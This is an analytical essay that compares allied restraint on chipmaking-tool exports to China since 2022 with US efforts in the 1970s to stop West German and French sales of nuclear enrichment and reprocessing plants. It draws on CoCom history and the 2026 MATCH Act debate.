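# Allied limits on chipmaking tool exports since 2022 compared with nuclear supplier restraint in the 1970s

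## The two cases and the goods at stake

In the 1970s the United States pressed West Germany and France not to sell plants that can yield material for nuclear weapons. Since 2022 it has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales to China of chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, coat, clean and inspect silicon wafers. In both cases the United States sought supplier restraint from its allies, meaning a state's decision to refuse or limit exports that its firms could profitably make. The main reason to use the nuclear case as a guide to the chip case is that it has half a century of results, compared with about four years. Few published works compare the two directly, so readers must draw most of the parallels from separate literatures.

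In both cases, US officials acknowledged that controls needed the cooperation of other suppliers. Ford (1976), in *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, conceded that the United States supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports and could not control the spread of plutonium technology alone. After the chip controls of October 2022, a US official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us" (quoted in Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, gives two standing reasons for bringing allies in: the buyer cannot turn to another source, and US exporters do not lose business to rivals under looser controls. The second reason is awkward to raise with an ally, who may suspect a commercial motive behind a security request.

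### From uranium ore to weapons material

Reactors and bombs both depend on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms by neutrons, but need very different fuel. Uranium-235, the only readily fissile material found in nature, makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The most common type of power reactor needs uranium with about 3 percent uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90 percent, or else nearly pure plutonium. These figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), which Congress commissioned during the dispute with the Europeans.

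The same study describes the fuel cycle. A mill recovers uranium oxide from ore, and a conversion plant turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel elements, which spend several years in the reactor. The spent fuel still contains about 0.9 percent uranium-235 and about 0.5 percent plutonium-239, which forms when the abundant uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The operator can store the spent fuel, or a reprocessing plant can chemically separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste and from each other for use in new fuel.

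Enrichment and reprocessing are the steps that can produce weapons material, and diplomats call the two together sensitive nuclear technology. A reactor without them is much less useful for making a bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it impossible to make an explosive from ordinary reactor uranium without an advanced enrichment plant. The plutonium in spent fuel stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until it is reprocessed.

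Inspection also works better at reactors than at enrichment and reprocessing plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. At a reactor, its inspectors can count a small number of separate fuel elements, but enrichment and reprocessing plants handle large flows of material in bulk. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspectors would struggle to detect a significant diversion from such plants by accounting alone, and that no safeguards could stop a government from openly seizing a plant and using it for weapons.

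Drawing on a career negotiating US nuclear agreements, McGoldrick (2011) argues in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* that a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant could leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on three months' notice and have a weapon soon afterwards. McGoldrick sees little evidence that a decision to build power reactors makes a weapons programme more likely.

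McGoldrick also judges that the buyers of the mid-1970s, among them South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, had no commercial rationale for sensitive plants. A country with only a few reactors can buy its fuel more cheaply than it can make it. But comparing fuel prices leaves out the risk that a supplier will default, as Brazil's had. In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, citing a lack of capacity, went back on commitments to supply enriched uranium to several customers, including Brazil's first nuclear power station. The Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany* traces Brazil's search for its own enrichment partly to that decision.

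### India's test, Europe's oil and Article IV

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device developed with the help of a civilian programme that Canada and the United States had largely supplied. According to Hilfrich's *Roots of Animosity* (2014), a history based mainly on German archives, most governments had until then treated civilian nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as separate matters. Washington concluded that this separation had failed and brought the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In May 1976 Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, called for a worldwide moratorium on exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants. In April 1977 his administration halted civilian fuel reprocessing at home and tried to persuade other countries to do the same. The National Academies' *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) records that France, Japan,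 Britain and the Soviet Union continued reprocessing.

The oil crisis of 1973 shaped European governments' nuclear policy. They had felt the shortages more sharply than the Americans, and nuclear power offered a way to import less energy. "The point of departure is energy needs, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty," the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told the London summit of May 1977. Bonn wanted a nuclear industry for its energy security, but a West German official put home demand at only 40 percent of the industry's business, so it had to find customers abroad.

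Both sides had their facts right. Civilian nuclear help had contributed to a bomb, and dependence on imported oil had hurt European economies. The two sides disagreed over which danger justified the greater sacrifice, and the sacrifice Washington proposed would fall mostly on European firms that had only recently become competitive.

The NPT of 1968 gave the Europeans a legal argument as well. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on their civilian programmes. In return, Article IV promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. According to Hilfrich, the guarantee of civilian use and export rights was the main reason West Germany signed. Bonn could therefore describe the sale of a reprocessing plant as part of the bargain.

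One weakness in West Germany's argument that the NPT entitled it to export was that its customer, Brazil, had not signed the treaty. US officials did not deny the entitlement, but replied that the treaty was no longer enough after India's nuclear test. They argued that safeguards would cover the plants German firms supplied, but that Brazil could use what it learned to build others for military purposes. In their view, the dangerous export was this knowledge, which inspectors could not track.

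### How a chip is printed, and who makes the machines

A chip consists of many patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern onto the resist from a master plate called a photomask. After a developing step removes part of the film, other machines etch away or deposit material, and further tools clean and inspect the result. A factory repeats this cycle dozens of times, so the lack of one type of tool can hold up the whole line.

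The wavelength of a scanner's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and place a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Factories can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion DUV by building up one fine pattern from several exposures, but this takes more steps and spoils more wafers.

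This overlap made immersion DUV the harder subject for the allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from a Washington think tank, ranks EUV first among five kinds of lithography and immersion DUV second, with three older kinds below them. It describes EUV as the easiest point on which to agree, since the Dutch government had stopped licensing those scanners for China in 2019. But a US commission on AI had already advised in 2021 that both EUV and immersion DUV would have to be off limits to constrain Chinese production at 16 nanometres and below, the range it thought most useful for advanced AI. (The figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing and no longer measures any one part of a chip.)

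No country makes every chipmaking tool. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market in 2019 for the machines that project patterns onto wafers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of EUV scanners, and it shares the immersion DUV market with Nikon of Japan. Canon, also Japanese, makes older types. Japanese firms, led by Tokyo Electron, also dominate the market for tools that coat and develop resist. US companies are strongest in deposition (Applied Materials), etching (Lam Research), and inspection and measurement (KLA).

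Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to withhold lithography machines that no US firm made, and to keep their companies from developing substitutes for the US tools that China could no longer buy. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace those US tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

In the nuclear case, only the problem of substitutes arose. Brazil first approached the US company Westinghouse, then turned to West Germany when Washington would not let Westinghouse supply sensitive plants. The two records suggest that the Dutch and the Japanese had more to withhold than the Germans did, which also gave them more to bargain with.

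### The US controls of 7 October 2022

The rule that started the chip dispute came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It covered finished products, namely advanced computing chips and goods for Chinese supercomputers, and it also covered the means of making chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds for a restricted factory:

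- processor-type ("logic") chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more

A Chinese-owned factory above these thresholds faced a "presumption of denial" for anything that needed a US licence, while foreign-owned factories in China got a case-by-case review. The rule also listed 11 types of advanced tool that no Chinese-owned factory could expect to obtain, whatever it made. Less specialised tools stayed available for older chips, so SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, could keep buying them for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones. US citizens and companies now needed a licence to support advanced production in China, even when all the equipment was foreign.

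The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), justifies the controls on grounds of military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights. Each concern involves AI, in which China had announced that it intended to lead the world by 2030. The bureau held that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and monitor its own citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell whether chips were for civilian or military use.

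It is unclear how much of the policy the weapons argument explains. CSIS points out that such passages exist mainly to show that an agency is acting within its legal powers, and that many export-control powers apply only to weapons of mass destruction. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, described a broader aim in December 2023, when she said that the United States was a couple of years ahead in AI and "No way are we going to let them catch up." An ally could accept the argument about nuclear weapons design and still be reluctant to help preserve an American lead.

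Chipmaking tools are less directly linked to military harm than nuclear goods are. A reprocessing plant produces plutonium, which is bomb material, while a scanner is used to make chips for computers that may or may not serve an army. Physics roughly determines what counts as weapons-grade uranium, but officials have to choose what counts as an advanced chip. Allen and Goldston note that Washington revised its definition in December 2024 and again in January 2025. An ally that agrees to such a limit cannot be sure what it will cover in two years.

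### The four allied suppliers

| Allied supplier | Buyer | Good | US request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Brazil | Reactors with enrichment and reprocessing plants | Delay, then give up, the sensitive plants | Kept the contract; in June 1977 stopped licensing new reprocessing exports |
| France | South Korea, Pakistan | Reprocessing plants | Cancel the sales | South Korea withdrew; France renounced new sales in December 1976 and left the Pakistani project in 1978 |
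| Netherlands | China | EUV and immersion DUV scanners | Withhold advanced scanners; do not replace US tools | No EUV licences since 2019; joined the understanding of January 2023 |
| Japan | China | Lithography, resist-processing and other tools | Withhold advanced tools; do not replace US ones | Joined the understanding of January 2023; own licensing rules that July |

McGoldrick attributes the French and German declarations to US pressure. Some officials preferred to call the January 2023 arrangement an "understanding" because the governments had yet to settle some details.

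### Five measures of comparison

*Scope* is the range of goods that a supplier will no longer sell, compared with what it still sells to the same buyer. Export lists, official declarations and shipment records show most of it, but they don't always show licensing practice. CSIS warned that the Dutch might move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change.

*Loss* means the sales that firms would have made without the restraint, minus any sales they made instead. Nobody can observe this directly, but company accounts and contract values, such as the 12 billion marks of the Brazilian deal, give a starting point. Estimates from interested parties should be discounted. In March 1977, for example, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt confronted the US secretary of state with figures for the German jobs at risk, and he had good reason to choose high ones.

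*Pressure* covers what the United States did, offered or threatened to change an ally's decision. Laws and regulations are on the public record, but much of the rest happens in private, and public statements can mislead. Schmidt claimed in October 1975 that Washington had never protested against the Brazilian agreement. His own ambassador then told him this was wrong, as Hilfrich found in the files.

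*Resentment* here means an ally's anger at how it was treated, not its regret at losing money. The two are hard to separate because a government that wants better terms has a motive to sound offended. Private records are the best evidence, since officials have less to gain from feigning anger among themselves. Historians have such records for the West German government in the 1970s. For the Dutch and Japanese governments since 2022, they have mostly interviews, leaks and parliamentary debates, so resentment may look milder in these cases only because there is less evidence.

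*Durability* is how long restraint survives changes of government, new commercial temptations and the easing of US pressure. Renewed declarations and the presence or absence of later sales show whether a policy has lasted, while the buyer's conduct shows whether it still works. German-Brazilian cooperation had almost stopped by the end of the 1970s, according to the Wilson Center, but in 1978 Brazil had begun a parallel nuclear programme outside international safeguards.

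## Four views on what the nuclear case shows

Few people who argue about chip controls mention the German and French sales of the 1970s. Those who think restraint can work cite nuclear history, but mainly its treaties and supplier lists. Those who expect the allies to drift apart cite the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, as do some who want a similar embargo now. The US legislators who want to compel the allies argue mainly from the current trade in chipmaking tools. The nuclear disputes are relevant to all these positions, and sometimes provide better evidence than the positions' supporters cite.

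### Restraint is possible and has begun again

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes the US rules of October 2022 as the "beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. He notes that the United States at first acted largely alone and that allies then joined. The regime depends on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which he thinks take part because they share some of Washington's concern about China and value their ties with the United States.

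His best evidence is that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, all in the United States or friendly countries, so only a few governments have to agree. By comparison, each dual-use good (one with both civilian and military uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of chip controls, because the disputes of the 1970s were about complete enrichment and reprocessing plants, which very few countries could sell. The count is good evidence that chip controls should be easier to run than today's controls on nuclear components, but weaker evidence that they should be easier than the agreement the United States sought with West Germany and France.

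Belfield proposes building on the existing controls with a "Secure Chips Agreement" similar to the nuclear safeguards system. The IAEA began work in 1957, and about a decade later the NPT reinforced it with Article III, which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards of a new international AI agency. Belfield describes the existing controls as simply cutting China off, whereas the agreement would give it a way to regain access. In that respect, his proposal is closer to the nuclear bargain than the existing controls are.

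He acknowledges that a ban encourages smuggling and domestic substitutes, and that the countries it targets may resent it as they resent the NPT. He also accepts that the case for the proposal would be much weaker if better AI stopped requiring more computing power.

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, uses nuclear history as precedent for a treaty it has drafted. The treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is for a coalition led by the US and China. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking tools to countries outside the treaty. To show that states have accepted similar clauses before, the team lists the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Cold War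 embargo and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it calls the recent US chip controls "especially relevant".

One provision of the draft resembles nuclear practice, whether or not by design. Members could normally sell each other chips, but a sale of chipmaking tools would need the agreement of the treaty's whole governing council, which would weigh the risk of the buyer diverting the tools or leaving the treaty. In the 1970s, Washington similarly distinguished between reactors and the plants that can produce weapons material. The risk of a buyer leaving the treaty is much like McGoldrick's concern about a state that leaves the NPT on three months' notice.

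The list of precedents provides little evidence about allies. It shows that governments have agreed to transfer bans, but not how hard it was to persuade reluctant exporters to join. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also makes China a founding member, so it addresses a different problem from controls that target China. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

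The French and German declarations of 1976 and 1977 would be better evidence for this view. Both governments had willing customers but gave up new sales of reprocessing plants within about two years of the contracts that had alarmed Washington. The chip controls are a comparable success. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the alignment with Japan and the Netherlands a significant milestone because the three governments imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside any standing regime, to deal with China. She credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the Biden administration's goodwill with allies, built partly through joint sanctions on Russia. But she describes the alignment as a single tactical victory. Neither ally ever matched every US control or barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

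### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Some scholars reject nuclear models for AI. Belfield lists six works by Afina and Lewis, Mecklin, Payne, Roberts and colleagues, Watson, and Drexel and Depp, all from 2023 and 2024, that criticize the idea of an IAEA for AI. He groups their criticisms into three arguments. The first is that governments broadly agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but have no such agreement about advanced AI. The second is that AI is intangible software, whereas nuclear material is physical. The third is that the IAEA has, in Watson's words, "already failed" as a model.

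He replies that tests of AI models will produce evidence about the danger, that training the largest models takes huge amounts of equipment and energy, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

The objections he reports concern an inspection agency for AI, not the export of chips or tools. The objection about software doesn't apply to a ban on selling scanners. The objection about agreement is stronger, because the Dutch and US governments may not fear the same thing. But the nuclear suppliers also disagreed about the danger, and West Germany still gave up new reprocessing exports. For chips, a better objection is that the official definition of an advanced chip keeps changing.

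### Allied restraint is fragile

In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Dartmouth professors Lind and Mastanduno expect the chip coalition to weaken over time. Their evidence comes from CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such controls expand, leak and set allies against each other.

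The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". CoCom's members had also wanted short lists, but the lists grew. A modern army draws on the whole economy, so officials could always find a military use for one more product. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to punish Moscow for actions such as the trial of a dissident and the invasion of Afghanistan. In Congress, sceptics of détente watched for embarrassing sales, and found one when trucks from a factory with Western equipment turned up in the Afghan war. Control officials learned to be cautious, and in the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

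In 1976 the Bucy Report added to the pressure to expand the lists. It argued that the Defense Department should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how needed to design and make them. US officials made the same argument in the nuclear dispute at almost the same time, when they told Bonn that the danger lay in what Brazilian engineers would learn. Lind and Mastanduno do not draw this parallel, but it supports their view, because know-how has no obvious boundary and controls on it tend to spread.

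They find similar growth in the chip controls since 2022. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements to another 43 countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries abroad from buying what their parent companies could not. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking tool. A former Biden administration official told them of a daily struggle against the Defense Department and other agencies to keep the controls narrow. The controls have also become part of trade bargaining. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of a particular Nvidia chip and of chip-design software, then relented by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. An ally that has given up sales for security has reason to object to such a bargain.

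A longer list is harder to police, and Lind and Mastanduno consider China a more difficult target than the Soviet Union was. Soviet agents stole or bought much of what CoCom withheld, but Soviet factories made poor use of it. Their managers had quotas to meet and no competitors, so adopting a new process was mostly a risk. Chinese companies compete in world markets, and in solar panels and batteries they have already adopted foreign technology and overtaken its inventors. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation, which is the most disputed part of their case.

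The United States then grows frustrated over leaks and acts against its allies. Washington was already angry that Europeans were pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviet Union, and after Poland declared martial law in 1981, it extended its sanctions to firms outside the United States. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their Soviet contracts.

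The nuclear case only partly fits this account. Carter's demands did grow. He first asked the allies to halt exports, then to end their own reprocessing as well, and several ignored the second demand. Yet West Germany gave up new reprocessing exports just two months after that demand. Washington annoyed the allies by overreaching but still got the export restraint it wanted most.

### CoCom as the closer precedent

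CoCom has an advantage over the nuclear case as a guide to the chip controls because it was aimed at a single rival power and its bloc. The nuclear guidelines applied to buyers generally, and South Korea, one of the disputed customers of the 1970s, was a US ally. CoCom also covered some of the same goods as the chip controls. In the 1980s a CIA official complained that the Soviets had illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and producing microelectronics. This reason for preferring the CoCom model is an inference from the two records, since writers who favour it do not weigh it against the nuclear one.

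Those who want to revive CoCom want to do so mostly because of how it worked. It had no treaty behind it, and its members met regularly in Paris, agreed common lists and applied each decision at the same time. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a "CoCom 2.0" for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, with chipmaking tools as its first subject. The present body for dual-use exports, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, can change its list only if all 42 members agree, and Russia, a member, has blocked updates since 2022. The article's hope for progress is the STRIDE Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026 and that would require the State Department to align controls with allies across the whole chip supply chain.

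CoCom's best-known failure shows that such a body has to contend with violations by companies in its own member countries. In 1987 US intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had far better propellers than Soviet industry had ever produced, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the improvement to computer-controlled milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the machines to Soviet buyers in breach of CoCom's rules.

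Toshiba had at first refused to sell its machines to the Soviets, but Lind and Mastanduno recount that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar ones. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". The United States had weakened the rules too. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members obtained thousands of exceptions a year, and under one, an American company sold the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings that probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

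The Toshiba-Kongsberg case helps to explain why Washington asked the Dutch and the Japanese not to supply substitutes for US chipmaking tools, since one supplier's lapse gives the next an excuse. It is less useful as a parallel to the Brazilian deal, because Toshiba and Kongsberg broke rules that their governments had accepted, whereas Bonn approved and defended the sale to Brazil. The case is therefore a better guide to enforcing export limits that governments have accepted than to persuading governments to accept them.

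How much CoCom achieved is also uncertain. Lind and Mastanduno cite a leading study by Philip Hanson, which concluded that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military technology. In 1978 a former head of the Defense Department's export controls thought the controls had contributed to a US lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, so it would be unwise to rely much on either.

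Lind and Mastanduno also argue that CoCom had better conditions than the chip coalition does. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, while the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China. The Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is Japan's largest trading partner and can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's members also met as a group, whereas Washington has negotiated with the chip suppliers one at a time.

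On some of these points the nuclear suppliers of the 1970s are the closer match:

| | CoCom | Nuclear suppliers in the 1970s | Chipmaking tools since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | One rival bloc | Many countries, some of them friendly | One rival power |
| Suppliers' fear of the buyer | Strong for most members | Slight in the case of Brazil | Stronger in Japan than in the Netherlands |
| Suppliers' stake in the trade | Small for most economies | Large for the reactor industry | Large for the toolmakers |
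| Coordination | Regular meetings and common lists | Common guidelines | Separate talks and national rules |

The chip case has a buyer like CoCom's but suppliers like those in the nuclear case. Much like Bonn in 1975, the Dutch government today has a leading export industry and a distant customer from which it expects no attack. Even the difference in buyers between the chip and nuclear cases is less clear on paper, because Japan has avoided naming China in its rules and European governments dislike singling out a country. The allied controls therefore look more like general guidelines than CoCom's lists did.

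Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two specialists in export controls, have called for "CoCom's daughter", a regime that would cover Russia, China and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force countries that depend on both the United States and China to choose between them. South Korea, for example, might decline to join, and Washington would then have to decide whether to punish an ally. Lind and Mastanduno also fear that a standing regime would take on other causes, such as human rights, which would make agreement harder to keep.

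### Alignment by compulsion

The MATCH Act's sponsors in Congress believe that waiting for the allies has already done too much harm. Their April 2026 bill would give allied governments 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking tools before the United States applied its own controls to their firms. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, lead the bill in the Senate, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads it in the House.

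US controls are stricter than Dutch or Japanese ones, so allied firms can sell and service equipment in China that American firms cannot. The sponsors of the MATCH Act call this "backfilling" and object that China still gets its tools while American companies lose the business. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by his office, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that the status quo "puts American companies last". One supporter, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, accuses foreign suppliers of free riding and of deliberately delaying their alignment. On this reasoning, a government whose firms profit from the gap has little incentive to act quickly, and a deadline would give it one.

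The sponsors present this as a fallback if diplomacy fails. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) requires officials to open talks as soon as the law takes effect, and the clause that would extend US controls is under the heading "exhaustion of diplomatic recourse". Chris Griswold of American Compass, a conservative think tank, describes the approach as "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary".

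The two parties describe the same facts, but Ricketts's wording puts more of the blame on the allies. His office calls the gap "Allied Asymmetry", in which allies provide tools that US firms may not sell. The Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) refers to "multilateral gaps", which adversaries have used to obtain the tools.

The commercial motive is explicit in both releases. In the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says that the bill will bring growth and jobs in chip manufacturing to the United States and allied countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorsed the bill, points out that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China. That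 helps to explain both why the sponsors want the gap closed and why the Dutch government is reluctant to close it. In November the Dutch trade minister told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. By then, according to American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, and a stronger version was in a Senate amendment to the annual defence bill.

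The sponsors do not cite the nuclear disputes, but the disputes give them some support. McGoldrick judged that US pressure produced the French and German declarations. The timing also helps the sponsors' case. Bonn took about two years after the Brazilian agreement to stop licensing new reprocessing exports. The chip allies reached their first understanding in three months, but Just Security dates the Dutch controls on older immersion DUV scanners to September 2024, nearly two years after the US rules.

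Delaying export limits probably does more harm with chipmaking tools than it did with nuclear plants. A reprocessing plant takes years to build, so a supplier can pull out halfway, as France did in Pakistan. Chinese firms, however, stockpiled scanners in the months before the Dutch rules took effect. Scanners don't go out of date too quickly to stockpile, as Belfield argues advanced chips do.

CoCom's history offers evidence both for and against compulsion. Just Security notes that the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end all US aid to any country that allowed controlled goods to reach the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Washington accepted a narrow list and generally deferred to its partners, and that the Europeans defied Washington when it tried to regulate their companies in the 1980s. Both accounts may be right, because threatening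 to withhold aid from countries still recovering from a war is very different from claiming control over what their firms sell. The Netherlands receives no such aid now, but ASML's machines contain US technology, which gives Washington another kind of leverage.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about why the allies gave way. Belfield attributes the chip alignment partly to shared concern about China, but a former US official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". It is also unclear why West Germany and France gave way in the 1970s. If India's nuclear test and later evidence about the buyers changed minds there, persuasion may work again, but if the two governments yielded because they depended on US protection, the nuclear case better supports the MATCH Act's sponsors.

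The export lists can show whether US requests keep growing after an ally's first concession, and whether an ally that refuses a new request still keeps the controls it already agreed to. Company accounts can help test the sponsors' complaint about backfilling by showing how much business allied firms have taken from American ones.

The views also conflict on what denial can achieve. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably will not be able to for years. Lind and Mastanduno believe Chinese firms are already adapting. If so, the allies may be giving up sales for a fairly short delay.

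The last question is whether a government that gave in to US pressure keeps refusing sales after the pressure eases. The chip controls are too recent to provide an answer, but five decades of nuclear exports should.

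## What West Germany and France stopped selling and what they still sold

West Germany and France gave up less than short accounts of the 1970s suggest. West Germany promised only to license no more exports of reprocessing plants, and it never cancelled its sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil. France made a similar promise that exempted its signed contract with Pakistan, though it later ended that contract too. Neither promise covered reactor sales.

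### The package of June 1975

On 27 June 1975 West German and Brazilian ministers signed two documents in Bonn. A Brazilian government note in the foreign ministry's official record, the Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil (1975), describes them as a framework agreement and an industrial cooperation protocol to carry it out. The official Brazilian text of the public framework agreement, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Acordo entre o Governo da República Federativa do Brasil e o Governo* (1975), covers every stage of the fuel cycle from uranium prospecting to reprocessing, along with the technical information for each.

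The agreement gives no numbers, prices or delivery dates. Those were presumably in the annexes to the protocol, which Washington had not seen. George Vest's *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs*, written for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in July 1975, lists up to eight reactors, a fuel fabrication plant, a pilot reprocessing plant and cooperation in enrichment. Hilfrich mentions two reactors, while Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, gives eight over 15 years. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, gives a range of two to eight and adds that German banks were to finance the first two, so probably two were firm and eight was the maximum. West Germany was also to receive 20 percent of the uranium ore recovered in Brazil.

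In Article III of their agreement, West Germany and Brazil each undertook to grant export licences, within their existing laws, when a firm applied to supply the other country. The only precondition was a safeguards agreement between the importing country and the IAEA. The arrangement was to run for 15 years and then renew automatically for five years at a time unless one side gave notice. Refusing a licence for the reprocessing plant would therefore have broken a promise to Brazil as well as disappointed a German company. This helps to explain why the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, answered President Carter with the legal maxim that agreements must be kept.

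West Germany also could not easily have sold the reactors alone. In April 1975 a US delegation asked it to delay only the sensitive parts of the package. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, West German officials replied that Brazil would not buy the reactors without enrichment and reprocessing. They had a commercial reason to say so, but the CIA later reached much the same view, concluding in a report that Cleary quotes that Brazil chose West Germany mainly because it was willing to provide an enrichment plant.

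### An enrichment method that Brazil did not want

Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier molecules, containing uranium-238, collect near the wall. It got the jet nozzle instead, a method that E. W. Becker had developed at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre and that nobody had yet used commercially. A nozzle plant mixes uranium hexafluoride with a light gas and drives the mixture around a tight curve. The heavier molecules concentrate towards the outside, and a sharp edge splits the stream in two. Each pass separates very little, so the plant must repeat the process many times and uses a great deal of electricity.

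Bandarra and the Wilson Center explain the switch differently. Centrifuge technology belonged to Urenco, an enrichment consortium of West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, and Bandarra reports that the Dutch and British vetoed its export. The Wilson Center says early drafts of the agreement included centrifuges until US officials pressed Bonn to offer the nozzle instead. Both may be right, since a Brazilian admiral later testified that the vetoes came "under the inspiration of the United States".

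Peter Hermes, who led the West German negotiators, preferred the nozzle because he thought it dangerous for European firms to sell centrifuges, which could produce weapons-grade uranium. He believed the nozzle would be hard to misuse because it was inefficient. West German officials also maintained that the uranium it produced would stay below 40 percent uranium-235, too low for a bomb. Bandarra considers this reasoning flawed because South Africa, which had licensed the process in 1974, later used nozzle technology for weapons.

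It is also doubtful whether the agreement itself limited enrichment. Bandarra cites Article III for a range of 1.9 to 3.2 percent, but Article III of the official Brazilian text contains no such figure. In that text, the 20 percent figure appears only in the definition of sensitive materials, which neither country could re-export without the supplier's consent.

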